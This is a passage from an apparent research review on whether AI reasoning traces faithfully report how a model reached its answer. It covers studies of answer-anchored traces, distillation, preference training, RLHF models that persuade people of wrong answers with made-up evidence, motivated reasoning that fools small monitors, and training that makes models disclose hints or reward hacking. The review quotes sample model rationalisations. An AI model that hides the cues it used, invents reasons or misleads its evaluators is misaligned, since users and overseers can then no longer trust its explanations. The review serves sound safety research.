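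H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far)

If the model is evenly split between four possible tokens without the response and two with it, its entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, so that token contributes 1 bit to the average.

For probabilistic anchoring, let S be the average number of bits of surprise per token of the response. The score is

(S given Q − S given Q and R) / S given Q

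with negative values set to zero. If reading the trace reduces the surprise from 2 bits per token to 0.5, the score is 0.75. A high score isn't necessarily a fault, because good reasoning should make its conclusion easier to predict. Peng and colleagues therefore scaled the trajectory and probabilistic scores against reference traces. At the low end were traces that the model wrote without seeing the response, and at the high end was the response itself, pasted in as the trace.

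The table gives the rescaled scores for four ways of asking for the reasoning. The last column is the share of traces in the lower half of the scale for both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring.

| Request | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Low on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the response | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
| Also hide the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
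| Hide it, with stronger warnings | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1% |
| Write an abstract plan first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% |

Asking the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in wording, but made the choice of each token depend more on the response. If this is right, the instruction makes misrepresentation harder to spot, because the trace looks more like independent reasoning while relying more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear, since the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, but their scores don't show that this tracking happens inside the model. The effect also depends on the measure. On an earlier measure of how evenly information is spread through the trace, the plain instruction to hide the answer scored slightly below the ordinary request after recalibration (10.65 compared with 10.88), and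 only the stronger version scored above it (11.53).

### Planning without the answer

The remedy in the last row of the table has two stages. The model first writes a skeleton, a list of steps with labels such as "plan", "inference" and "backtrack". Each step has a short summary that leaves out specific values, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full trace from the skeleton. It can see the response at both stages, but the skeleton gives it something else to follow.

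Models sometimes dropped the labels or put details of the answer in the skeleton, so Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned a teacher to use the format reliably and trained students on its traces. Two other models rated how far 500 traces seemed to be driven by the answer. The average rating fell from 3.56 with the ordinary request to 2.70 with this distilled version when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, and from 4.48 to 3.04 when GPT-5.4 was.

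The skeleton makes a trace depend less on the answer, but it doesn't add a statement that the answer was in the prompt. The trace can still present a known conclusion as a discovery, though more of its steps would make sense to someone who didn't know the conclusion.

Student models scored higher after training on these traces. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on ordinary backward reasoning, 56.3 with skeletons and 59.5 with the distilled version. On the 2025 AIME problems, all three kinds of training lowered its score, from 70.0% to 33.3%, 40.0% and 44.2% respectively.

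It is unclear how much of the fall from 70.0% to 33.3% came from showing the answer, because the training questions contained little competition mathematics and the AIME comparison has no student trained on ordinary forward reasoning. A smaller comparison on ArenaHard includes such a student, which scored 45.2, while a student trained on ordinary backward reasoning scored 44.0. All these results measure the quality of answers, so they don't show whether the students' own traces omit or misrepresent anything.

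### What the student inherits

Lee and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. Qwen3-8B wrote two reasoning traces for each of 935 mathematics problems, one after seeing only the problem and the other after also seeing the answer and being asked to reason towards it. The researchers kept only the traces that reached the correct answer, then trained one copy of the model on each set.

The copy trained on the forward traces scored 95.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, about the same as the original model. The copy trained on the backward traces scored 78.9%. On AIME problems, the two copies scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively. The backward traces were shorter on average, but cutting the forward traces to the same lengths left the MATH-500 score at 95.0%, so length doesn't explain the drop. Training on backward traces from two unrelated teachers also lowered Qwen3-8B's performance.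 On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, which require little derivation, performance didn't clearly fall.

The student trained on backward traces also learned to state the answer early. Lee and colleagues counted a trace as "answer-first" if the final answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning. The share was 47.4% in the backward training traces and 26.6% in the forward ones. When the students solved new problems without seeing any answers, the share was 48.7% for the student trained on backward traces and 36.5% for the one trained on forward traces. On problems that both students and the original model solved, the gap was 9.4 points. Part of this gap arises because the first student writes longer traces, so an answer that appears after the same number of words is more likely to fall in the first fifth. When Lee and colleagues looked for the answer within a fixed number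 of characters instead, the gap on these problems narrowed to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

The student therefore becomes worse at finding answers, in addition to picking up a tone of voice. It is less clear whether it also learns to misrepresent its reasoning. A trace that gives an answer followed by an argument for it shows fairly plainly that the answer came first, unless the trace presents the answer as a result of the later argument. Lee and colleagues didn't alter the students' derivations to see whether the answers changed, so their results can't settle this question.

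A further experiment shows why early answers are a poor guide to honesty. Training on only the 438 backward traces that stated the answer early gave a score of 64.2%, while training on forward traces for the same problems gave 94.0%. When Lee and colleagues deleted the line where each backward trace first gave the answer, the score rose to 88.8%. The deletion improved the training data but also removed the clearest sign that the writer had known the answer from the start.

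The wording of the request mattered too. When the model saw the answer but was told to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the student scored 90.7%. With two more neutral requests, students scored 93.7% and 94.3%. Most of the drop in score therefore came from asking the model to argue towards the answer rather than from letting it see the answer. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that hiding the answer increased anchoring. The difference may be because Lee and colleagues used short mathematical answers that the model could derive, while Peng and colleagues supplied whole responses.

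Backward reasoning does less harm when developers use it only for problems the model has failed to solve, as STaR does. When Lee and colleagues added backward traces for such problems, the score fell from 95.2% to 91.2%, although these traces made up 45.8% of the training data.

Imitation may also change what a student attends to. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) compared which sentences of a trace a teacher and a student attended to most. After the student trained on the teacher's traces, one measure of agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.78. Most of the agreement existed before training, and attending to the same sentences doesn't mean the two models reach answers the same way.

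### Learning from a teacher's own solutions

Imitation can make reasoning traces worse even when the teacher's are good. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on a DeepSeek model's solutions to medical exam questions. The student's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, but a judge model found errors in 50.3% of the steps it could assess, up from 30.6% before training and compared with 17.3% for the teacher. A clinical expert who reviewed 150 steps without knowing their source found the same order, with the teacher best and the trained student worst. Filtering for correct answers would not have solved the problem, because the error rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5% on questions the student got right both before and after training.

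These are errors about medicine, and they may be honest mistakes. Jiang and colleagues tested the alternative, that the student had settled on an answer first and then written claims to support it. They asked the student for an answer at successive points in the trace. After training, the average probability of the answer before any reasoning fell from 0.75 to 0.64, and the student settled on its answer slightly later, the opposite of what this alternative would predict. Imitation seems to have made the student depend more on its trace. This counts against the prediction that copied derivations stop affecting the answer, at least when the student lacks the knowledge to answer with confidence.

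Results differ for reading comprehension. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B questions about scientific papers, then changed the fact in each paper that determined the answer. Before training, the model kept its old answer in 20.1% of the cases it had originally got right. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 23.7%, and training on a larger model's correct reasoning traces raised it to 29.6%. Training on the traces also lowered the share of relevant claims in the model's responses that the scientific paper supported, from 69.8% to 64.2%.

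Students that copied reasoning therefore became more likely to keep an answer the paper no longer supported. A trace that credits the paper for an answer the model already preferred misstates where the answer came from, but an unsupported claim can also result from misreading the paper. The strongest evidence for a link with prior knowledge comes from a related method, on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes its own response and the teacher supplies a target for each token. It raised the share of retained answers to 35.8%. The increase was about 5 points on questions where the original model had the weakest preference for an answer before reading, and about 20 points where it had the strongest. This fits the prediction that the risk is greatest where the student has its own way of reaching the answer, though Xu and colleagues measured only what the models answered, not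 how they reached those answers.

### Missing guesses and doubts

Imitation might instead teach models to omit false starts and doubts, if the recorded traces leave them out. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how much less doubt a model expresses when it can see a solution. They counted uses of ten words, including "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe", in responses from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model used these words an average of 182.5 times per response when it saw only the problem, and 8.8 times when it also saw a full solution with its reasoning. The responses were also much shorter, but that explains only part of the drop, because the rate per 1,000 tokens fell from about 14 to 5.

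When Kim and colleagues trained the model on 800 correct responses that it wrote with a solution in view, its score on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training it on 800 correct responses that it wrote from the problems alone, with its doubts included, lowered the score only to 51.0%, so the correctness filter did not cause the larger drop. The responses written with a solution in view were about a sixth as long as the others, so brevity may account for some of the damage. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar loss in models trained on their own traces with expressions of doubt suppressed. The score of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 80.0% to 43.3%.

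Other kinds of distillation don't consistently remove expressions of doubt. In the medical experiment, the student's use of hedging words barely changed, even though its claims became much less reliable. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) reports that expressions of doubt became more frequent during on-policy self-distillation, in which one copy of a model guides another, but Kim and colleagues found that they became rarer with a method from the same family.

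A model with the solution in its prompt has little reason for doubt, so its confident trace may reflect genuine confidence, even though it omits the reason for that confidence. A student that copies the confident style without having the solution may still be uncertain and omit its doubts from the trace. It may also have stopped considering alternatives, in which case the trace accurately records worse reasoning. The loss of accuracy is compatible with both, and separating them would require a measure of the student's uncertainty that doesn't rely on its words. Counts of doubt words also can't show whether a student would mention a professor's hint, which researchers can test more directly by fine-tuning on traces that disclose hints.

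## Experiments with preference training and graded reasoning

Preference training should teach a model to misrepresent its reasons if the judge prefers plausible explanations and can't check whether they are true. In the most direct test, *Truthful or Fabricated?* by Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, reward models gave lower scores to responses that disclosed using information the prompt had forbidden, and training on those scores usually made the model rely on that information more. This supports a narrower claim, because the model already left most of this use out of its explanations before training, and the study counted failures to disclose it but not invented reasons.

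### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

An earlier experiment shows that rewarding persuasion can produce false content. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. A reward model that imitated human judgements scored each response. The researchers then gave people three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

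People approved more of the models' answers after training, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points depending on the reward model, although the answers were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for this task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one built from users' votes on a chatbot comparison site. According to participants' feedback, the trained models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or made-up evidence.

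This evidence was about the passage. A made-up quotation misrepresents the model's reasons only if the model presents it as what led to the answer. Wen and colleagues didn't test what had led to the answers. To test that, researchers need a cue whose influence they can measure.

### A forbidden book of solutions

Ferreira and colleagues put useful information in the prompt and told the model not to use it. They did this in two tasks.

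In the book task, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" with three problems and the solutions to two of them. One of the solved problems is the one the model has to answer, but the prompt also includes an instruction not to use the solutions.

In the pronoun task, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence, such as one about a client who has heard good things about a toolmaker's service. The prompt includes an instruction not to rely on gender stereotypes about jobs.

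Ferreira and colleagues measured the cue's influence by running each question again without it. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each response gave the book or a stereotype as the reason for its answer. On a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, its judgments matched theirs for 95% of responses in the book task but only 79% in the pronoun task, where it often found stereotyping that they did not.

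The most closely tested model was Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chatbot told to think step by step. Its reasoning is part of the response, so the reward model scores it. The experiment therefore combines preference training with direct reward on reasoning.

Before using the reward models on this chatbot, Ferreira and colleagues tested how one of them scored different responses. For each of 200 algebra problems, they used a larger model to write a wrong response, a correct response that admitted using the book and a correct response that didn't. When the prompt forbade using the solutions, the correct responses that admitted it scored lower than those that didn't. Without that rule, both kinds scored highly. The reward model seems to have lowered scores for breaking the rule, rather than for admissions in general.

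Other judges may penalize admissions more broadly. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), GPT-4o acted as a reward model and, in 63% to 71% of cases, preferred responses that didn't disclose a cue, depending on which reasoning model had written them. An instruction in the prompt could explain this preference for some cues, but the preference was also strong when the cue was a professor's opinion, which came with no such instruction. Nobody trained a model on GPT-4o's choices, so this result shows only what the judge prefers.

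### Choosing the best of sixteen responses

A reward model can influence what users see without being used to train the chatbot. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Ferreira and colleagues used two reward models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters. The table gives the larger model's results in percent.

| | One response | Best of 16 | One response, cue removed | Best of 16, cue removed |
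|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book task: correct | 75.2 | 93.6 | 56.4 | 78.6 |
| Book task: acknowledges the book | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Pronoun task: stereotyped | 56.7 | 72.4 | 49.1 | 51.5 |
| Pronoun task: acknowledges a stereotype | 23.3 | 30.3 | 9.8 | 8.1 |

In the book task, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% while acknowledgement fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model was mostly selecting better mathematics, so these changes don't show growing concealment. Accuracy rose even more when the book didn't contain the solution, which reduced the benefit of having it from 18.8 percentage points to 15.0.

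The fall in acknowledgement could also be due to chance, since the figures varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points between repeated runs. The model usually failed to acknowledge the solution's influence even before selection, and the reward model did little to change this. The solution must have influenced at least 18.8% of the original responses, but only 2.7% acknowledged it, so the model acknowledged the solution in at most about one in seven of the responses it influenced. After selection, the share was at most about one in nine.

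A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, did become more dependent on the solution. Selection raised its accuracy from 52.6% to 90.3%, and the benefit of having the solution grew from 11.8 to 17.5 percentage points. Its rate of acknowledging the solution fell from 3.0% to 2.2%.

In the pronoun task, selection raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4%. The share hardly changed when the sentence named no profession, so the effect of the profession grew from 7.6 points to 20.9, even though the prompt had told the model to ignore it.

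It is harder to judge whether the stereotyping also became more hidden. Acknowledgement rose from 23.3% to 30.3%, and Ferreira and colleagues point out that it rose more slowly than stereotyping did. However, naming a profession raised acknowledgement by 13.5 points before selection and 22.2 points after it, in both cases more than it raised stereotyping. These averages can't show how much the model left out, because the judge raised false alarms. There might be little omission to explain if every acknowledgement were genuine, but the false alarms make that unlikely.

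### Training on the reward model's choices

Selection does not change the chatbot itself, so Ferreira and colleagues trained it with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely than the other. For each training question, the chatbot wrote ten responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. The book task had 3,000 training questions and the pronoun task had 2,541.

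Training made Llama 3.1 8B use the forbidden solutions more. Before training, the solutions improved the accuracy of the model's single most likely response by 18.1 points. After training, they improved it by 22.8 points with the smaller reward model and 23.9 with the larger. For Llama 3.2 3B, the improvement rose from 7.9 points to 24.4 and 26.2, respectively.

In Llama 3.1 8B, acknowledgement of the book rose from 1.6% to just over 4% with either reward model. The model also used the book more, and still failed to acknowledge nearly all of this use. The rise doesn't fit a simple account in which training on the reward model's preferences makes acknowledgement rarer. One possible reason is that there were so few acknowledgements to penalise. If hardly any of the ten responses to a question mention the book, most pairs train the model only to prefer right answers, and using the solution is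 an easy way to get them.

In the pronoun task, training with the larger of the two reward models raised the influence of the profession from 4.8 points to 17.6, while acknowledgement stayed near 26%. More than half of this increase came from sentences without a profession, where the model's answers became more balanced. With the smaller reward model, the influence rose only to 7.9 points, but acknowledgement fell from 26.3% to 15.1%. It fell by about as much when the sentence named no profession, so training seems to have made the model talk less about gender and jobs in general, not just hide a stereotype that decided its answer.

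Ferreira and colleagues also counted failures response by response. They called an explanation unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The answer was the one the cue favoured.
- The answer was different when they removed the cue.
- The explanation didn't acknowledge the cue.

In the pronoun task, the share of such explanations rose from 13.7% to 20.8% after training with the larger reward model, but was 13.2% after training with the smaller one. When the majority answer from 16 responses was used instead, the share rose from 14.1% to 25.0% with the larger reward model and fell to 9.8% with the smaller. The effect of preference training evidently depends on which reward model is used.

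Some of these cases are probably accidents, because replacing a word can change a close decision in either direction. Before training, 13.7% of pronoun answers met all three conditions, but naming the profession raised the share of stereotyped answers by only 4.8 points, so at least 8.9% of answers must have moved away from the stereotype when the profession was named. If wording alone caused those shifts, it could have caused a similar number toward the stereotype, which would account for most of the 13.7%. After training with the larger reward model, at least 3.2% of answers moved away from the stereotype, so the real increase in unacknowledged stereotyping may be larger than the increase in the count.

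### Silent or invented reasons

The judge checked whether the response explicitly said that the book or a stereotype justified the answer, so it would count omitting that reason, inventing a derivation and denying the reason as the same failure.

Ferreira and colleagues print a few responses, some of which contain invented reasons. In one example, a dental assistant tells a patient that he or she will soon start a procedure. The trained model chose "she", saying that "she" is increasingly the default singular pronoun in formal English. When the sentence said "person" instead, the original model chose "he", calling it the more traditional default. The trained model's explanation leaves out the profession and offers a doubtful grammar rule in its place, so it appears to both omit and misstate the model's reasons.

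But the original model did the same thing. When asked about a file clerk, a job the dataset treats as stereotypically female, it described "her" as the most neutral option. When the sentence contained "person", it chose "him". So preference training can't have created this behavior, though it may have made it more common.

The printed example from the book task is closer to plain omission. The question is how long a man takes to finish five tablets if he takes one every 15 minutes. The correct answer is 60 minutes, because he takes the first tablet at the start. Without the solution, the original model multiplied 5 by 15 and answered 75. With the book's solution in its prompt, it explained, as the book does, that he takes the tablets at 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes. It didn't credit the book, but it may have followed those steps to reach the answer. If so, its explanation left out the source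 but described steps it actually used.

After preference training, the model handled the same problem less smoothly. It added the five times together to get 150 minutes, noted that this wasn't one of the options, and then took 60 minutes from what it called the "given data". This nearly makes it clear that the answer didn't come from the calculation, whereas a reward for plausible explanations should have produced a tidier one.

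These examples are too few to estimate a rate. To do that, researchers would have to classify the unacknowledged responses as silent or invented, before and after training. For derivations in the book task, they would also have to change individual steps and see whether the answer changed.

### Giving the reward model a causal test

Ferreira and colleagues also tried telling the reward model when the chatbot had relied on the cue. They compared the chatbot's answer with its answer to the same question without the cue. If the comparison suggested that the cue had mattered, they added a sentence such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the response before the reward model scored it.

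They tried two rules for adding the sentence. The broad rule adds it whenever the model's answers with and without the cue differ. The strict rule also requires the answer with the cue to be the one the cue favours. The strict rule makes fewer mistakes, but it can be used only when you know which answer the cue favours.

With best-of-16 selection and the larger reward model, the strict rule removed 41% of the solution's effect on accuracy and 71% of the profession's effect on stereotyping, while the broad rule removed 9% and 32%, respectively. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the benefit came from the causal test, not the wording alone.

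The next table gives the percentage of explanations that Ferreira and colleagues counted as unfaithful after preference training. Each figure comes from the model's single most likely response.

| Training | Book task, smaller reward model | Book task, larger reward model | Pronoun task, smaller reward model | Pronoun task, larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.8 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
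| Ordinary reward model | 25.7 | 27.2 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| With the broad rule | 24.5 | 28.3 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| With the strict rule | 22.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 12.3 |

The remedy brought the rate below its starting level in the pronoun task, but did little more than cancel the effect of preference training in the book task. Across both tasks and both ways of choosing the answer, the rate was lower than with an ordinary reward model in 14 of 16 comparisons.

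The remedy works mainly by making the model use the cue less, and has little effect on how often the model admits using it. Under best-of-16 selection with the strict rule, acknowledgement was 1.8% in the book task and 29.0% in the pronoun task, almost the same as with the ordinary reward model. Acknowledgement barely changes because the added sentence appears whether or not the response already admits using the cue, so admitting it brings no advantage. The reward model scores a response that uses the cue lower than one that didn't need it, even if the response admits the use.

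This is a good outcome for a cue that the model should ignore, such as a stereotype. It would be less useful for a doctor who wants the model to consider a patient's age and state how age affected the diagnosis.

The test also requires knowing which cue to remove, which Ferreira and colleagues consider the main obstacle to wider use. They suggest having a language model search prompts for a list of sensitive features and rewrite them. In a preliminary trial on 300 questions about software, models trained on the book task still relied less on the solutions, though the reduction was smaller. The differences were mostly within the variation between runs, and the rate of acknowledgement did not change.

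### Training that rewards the conclusion

Ferreira's reward models graded both the reasoning and the answer. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) mostly rewarded the conclusion alone, and their models still learned to produce more slanted arguments. Howe and Carroll were studying motivated reasoning, psychologists' term for reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants by stressing the points in its favour and playing down the rest.

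Llama 3 8B was trained in five settings. One rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Two involved choosing between a safe option and a gamble, with one rewarding caution and the other risk. The last two involved choosing between a smaller payoff now and a larger one later, with one rewarding the immediate payoff and the other the delayed one. Each setting had 230 to 238 training prompts.

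In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, with its reasoning and answer in separate tags. Howe and Carroll labelled the highest-scoring response good and the lowest-scoring one bad, then trained the model on these labels. Finally, they gave the trained model a "constitution", a set of principles in its prompt that called for the opposite of what it had learned. For instance, a model trained to take the payoff now was told to consider which option would bring the greatest long-term benefit.

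As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and their reasoning became more slanted in all five settings. One model's reasoning for taking an immediate payoff was "I may not even need it in a year". Another's was that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would help fight racism. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples, and 46 of those scores were within a point of Gemini's.

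The rise may reflect a change in the models' choices more than a change in their explanations. Genuine reasoning declined at about the same pace as obedience to the constitution. A model that had always made excuses when it violated the constitution would show the same pattern if it began violating it more often. To separate the two effects, Howe and Carroll would need to compare only responses that violated the constitution, from early and late in training.

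In the four settings about choices, the training reward didn't depend on the reasoning. A program gave 1 if the model recommended the right option and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for misplaced tags. For the harmful requests, another copy of Llama 3 8B rated "the completion" from 1 for refusal to 10 for full compliance. This rating may have covered the reasoning too, although Howe and Carroll say their training put no direct pressure on it. The result for harmful requests is therefore slightly weaker evidence about the effect of rewarding outcomes alone, but the other four settings show the same trend.

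Slanted reasoning can therefore become more common even when training doesn't reward plausible explanations. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already been through preference training before the experiment, so it may have learned how to write such arguments earlier. The new training gave it a preference that conflicted with the instructions.

The prompts also encouraged the model to justify its answers after the fact. In the four settings about choices, the question of which option the model thought correct came before the instruction to work through the constitution. Howe and Carroll repeated the test using prompts with a simple instruction to follow the constitution. The models obeyed more often, but in most settings slanted reasoning still increased with training, though less smoothly than with the original prompts.

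### When a slanted argument is an honest record

Howe and Carroll treat motivated reasoning as separate from faithfulness. A model's slanted arguments might lead it to its answer, in which case its trace accurately records bad reasoning. A model might also write a careful, balanced argument that played no part in producing its answer.

Their experiment doesn't show which of these happened. If the slanted arguments led to the answer, the trace doesn't misrepresent how the model reached it. If training had already settled the answer, the trace omits the learned preference that decided it and wrongly presents the arguments as the reason. Howe and Carroll believe the model didn't need to reason to answer these questions, which makes the second possibility plausible. They could test it by replacing the arguments in a trace with balanced ones and checking whether the recommendation changed. Where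 the prompt asked for the preferred option first, the trace at least shows that the conclusion came before the argument.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) uses "motivated reasoning" for behavior that does involve both failures. In its experiments, a hint shifts the model's answer, and the trace argues for the hinted option without mentioning the hint. A probe on the activations could predict this before the model wrote anything, about as well as a monitor that read the entire trace. Because the two studies use the same term for different things, their results shouldn't be combined as evidence about misrepresentation.

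Slanted reasoning can mislead a reader whether or not it is an honest record. Howe and Carroll used an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B to monitor whether responses followed the constitution. They looked for violations that the monitor caught when given only the answer but missed when also given the reasoning. These became more common during training in every setting. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, they occurred in no more than 2 of about 60 responses, and the number didn't grow. The Llama result matters in practice because developers often use small monitors to save time and money, but it is evidence about monitorability, not about omission or misrepresentation.

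### Grading the trace itself

Some developers have graded reasoning traces, whether by accident or on purpose. Howe and Carroll warn that rewarding reasoning directly can hide misconduct instead of removing it. Korbak and colleagues raise the possibility that rewards on outputs can also affect traces, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) includes this effect among the pressures that can reshape a trace.

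The effect of training depends on what the grader rewards. Rubrics that marked whole mathematical solutions reduced unsupported leaps, whereas the reward models in the book task gave higher scores to responses that concealed a broken rule. A rubric for sound mathematics creates an incentive to hide the use of a hint only if it also penalises that use.

### Explanations after ordinary preference training

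The book and pronoun tasks give models a strong motive to conceal something. Evidence from questions without such a motive is more favourable to preference training. Like the experiments with shorter traces, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's explanation helps other models predict that model's answer to a related question. Across 18 models, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. In a comparison of Olmo 3 versions from different stages, this score seemed to rise throughout the training after pretraining, which includes preference training.

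Mayne and colleagues also looked for signs that models disguise reasons people would disapprove of. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer to the related question wrong. If preference training had taught models to hide social bias, these explanations should be most common when the two questions differ in someone's sex or race. In a task about predicting income, they were more common when the questions differed in education or occupation, while sex, race and age made almost no difference. They conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting their use of relevant facts into words.

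Moral dilemmas were a partial exception, where explanations removed only 6.0% of prediction errors, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. The stated principle can't be the whole reason for the first choice, so the explanation omits the role of gender and probably misrepresents the decision. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this dilemma.

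The average score can improve even as a model conceals particular things more often. Its explanations can become more useful for predicting diabetes diagnoses while it learns not to mention a broken rule. The score also counts omission and misrepresentation together. Preference training looks much worse on a different measure. Zahraei and colleagues found that it increased the unfaithfulness of summaries more than any other training stage, and shifted it towards reversing what the source said without acknowledging the change.

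The harm in these experiments seems to depend on whether the judge penalises the model for admitting its reasons. Developers can choose preferences that don't penalise this. For example, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) samples several reasoning traces for each question, scores them on a measure of faithfulness, and trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring trace to the lowest.

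## Experiments that train models to disclose

A reward that depends only on the answer gives a model no incentive to mention a hint in its reasoning. If that is why models leave hints out, teaching or rewarding disclosure should reduce the omissions. It usually does, and with one method, a model went from crediting 8% of the hints that influenced it to crediting 94%. But this training can work without removing the original cause of the omissions, and it may also lead a model to make false admissions.

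### Teaching disclosure before a flawed reward

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, taught Llama 3.1 8B to admit using hints and then rewarded it for using them. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer on a multiple-choice question. The training had two stages:

1. In verbalization fine-tuning, the model imitated traces that credit a hint. To make these, the researchers looked for questions where a hint had changed the model's answer but the trace didn't admit it. They took the trace the model had written without the hint, and Claude Sonnet 4 edited it to give the hint as the reason for the new answer.
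2. In reinforcement learning, a program rewarded the wrong answer that the hint favoured. On the tenth of questions that had no hint, it rewarded the right answer. It ignored the trace.

The fine-tuning covered two kinds of hint, and the reinforcement learning added five others, such as a professor's opinion. The table gives average results for those five. The model in the last row had learned to ignore hints by training on questions that contained hints and imitating the reasoning it had produced without them.

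| Preparation | Credits an influential hint, before reinforcement learning | Credits it, after | Follows the hint without crediting it, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |
| Training to ignore hints | 4% | 1% | 99% |

The last column is a share of all responses to questions with hints. After reinforcement learning, all three models followed the hint at least 99% of the time, so the gap between 88% and 6% comes from differences in disclosure, not in hint use. Both figures describe models that had been through the same reinforcement learning. Before it, hints changed few answers, and the corresponding figures were 9% and 6%. By contrast, the causal test that *Truthful or Fabricated?* gave to reward models reduced the use of cues but hardly changed how often models disclosed using them.

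Disclosure rose from 43% to 94% during training that never rewarded it directly, seemingly because it helped the model earn this particular reward. A trace that includes "I'll go with the professor" almost always ends in the professor's answer, while silent traces often ended in the right answer, which earned no reward. By the gradient argument, training should then favour disclosing traces. Drift towards the more common habit can't explain the rise, because silence was slightly more common at the start. The model with no preparation probably produced too few disclosing traces for training to reinforce, and it learned to follow hints silently. Turpin and colleagues give a similar explanation, that fine-tuning changes which strategies the model tries and so which ones the reward reinforces.

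The effect extended to three kinds of hint that the researchers had left out of the reinforcement learning. The models still came to follow these hints about 70% of the time. The model with verbalization fine-tuning followed a hint without crediting it in 15% of responses, compared with 63% for the model without this fine-tuning. All the hints were fairly similar, though, and Turpin and colleagues expect the method to work less well for more unusual ones. They also warn that learning to discuss ways of exploiting a reward may lead a model to find some it would otherwise have missed.

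### Rewarding traces that predict other answers

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded reasoning traces that help a reader predict the model's behaviour, rather than supplying admissions about particular hints. Their main model, gpt-oss-120b, answers a two-option question that contains a hint. Another model, the simulator, reads the question, trace and answer, and predicts what gpt-oss-120b would answer without the hint. The trace earns a reward if the prediction is right. If the hint changed the answer, the trace needs to show that. If it didn't, claiming to have followed the hint would mislead the simulator and lose the reward.

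When a trace fails this test, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it up to ten times, stopping when the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely.

Hase and Potts report g-mean, the square root of the g-mean² score in OpenAI's tests, so their figures look higher for the same performance. Training raised g-mean by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one of them, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw the answer but not the trace did no better after training than before, so the improvement came from the traces.

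Training the same way on hints that argue against an answer, such as a leaked comment marking an option as incorrect, brought little improvement. These hints changed 18% of another model's answers (Qwen3-235B), nearly as many as the 22% changed by ordinary hints. But g-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for ordinary hints. The model had trained on these hints and learned its training questions perfectly, but the habit of disclosing them didn't carry over to new questions. Hase and Potts suspect this is because language models handle negation poorly. A missing incentive can't fully explain these omissions, because they continued after the researchers supplied one.

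The method also did much less for influences other than hints. In a second version, a model wrote a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least", and the simulator predicted the answer to it. Accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four question sets the gain came from more consistent answers rather than better traces. One difficulty is that a model can see a hint but can't know which detail the related question will change. Hase and Potts tested a similar case by putting the hint only in the other question. The trained model had to guess which hint to discuss, and might write about a leaked comment when the other question quoted a professor.

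### Why rewriting worked faster

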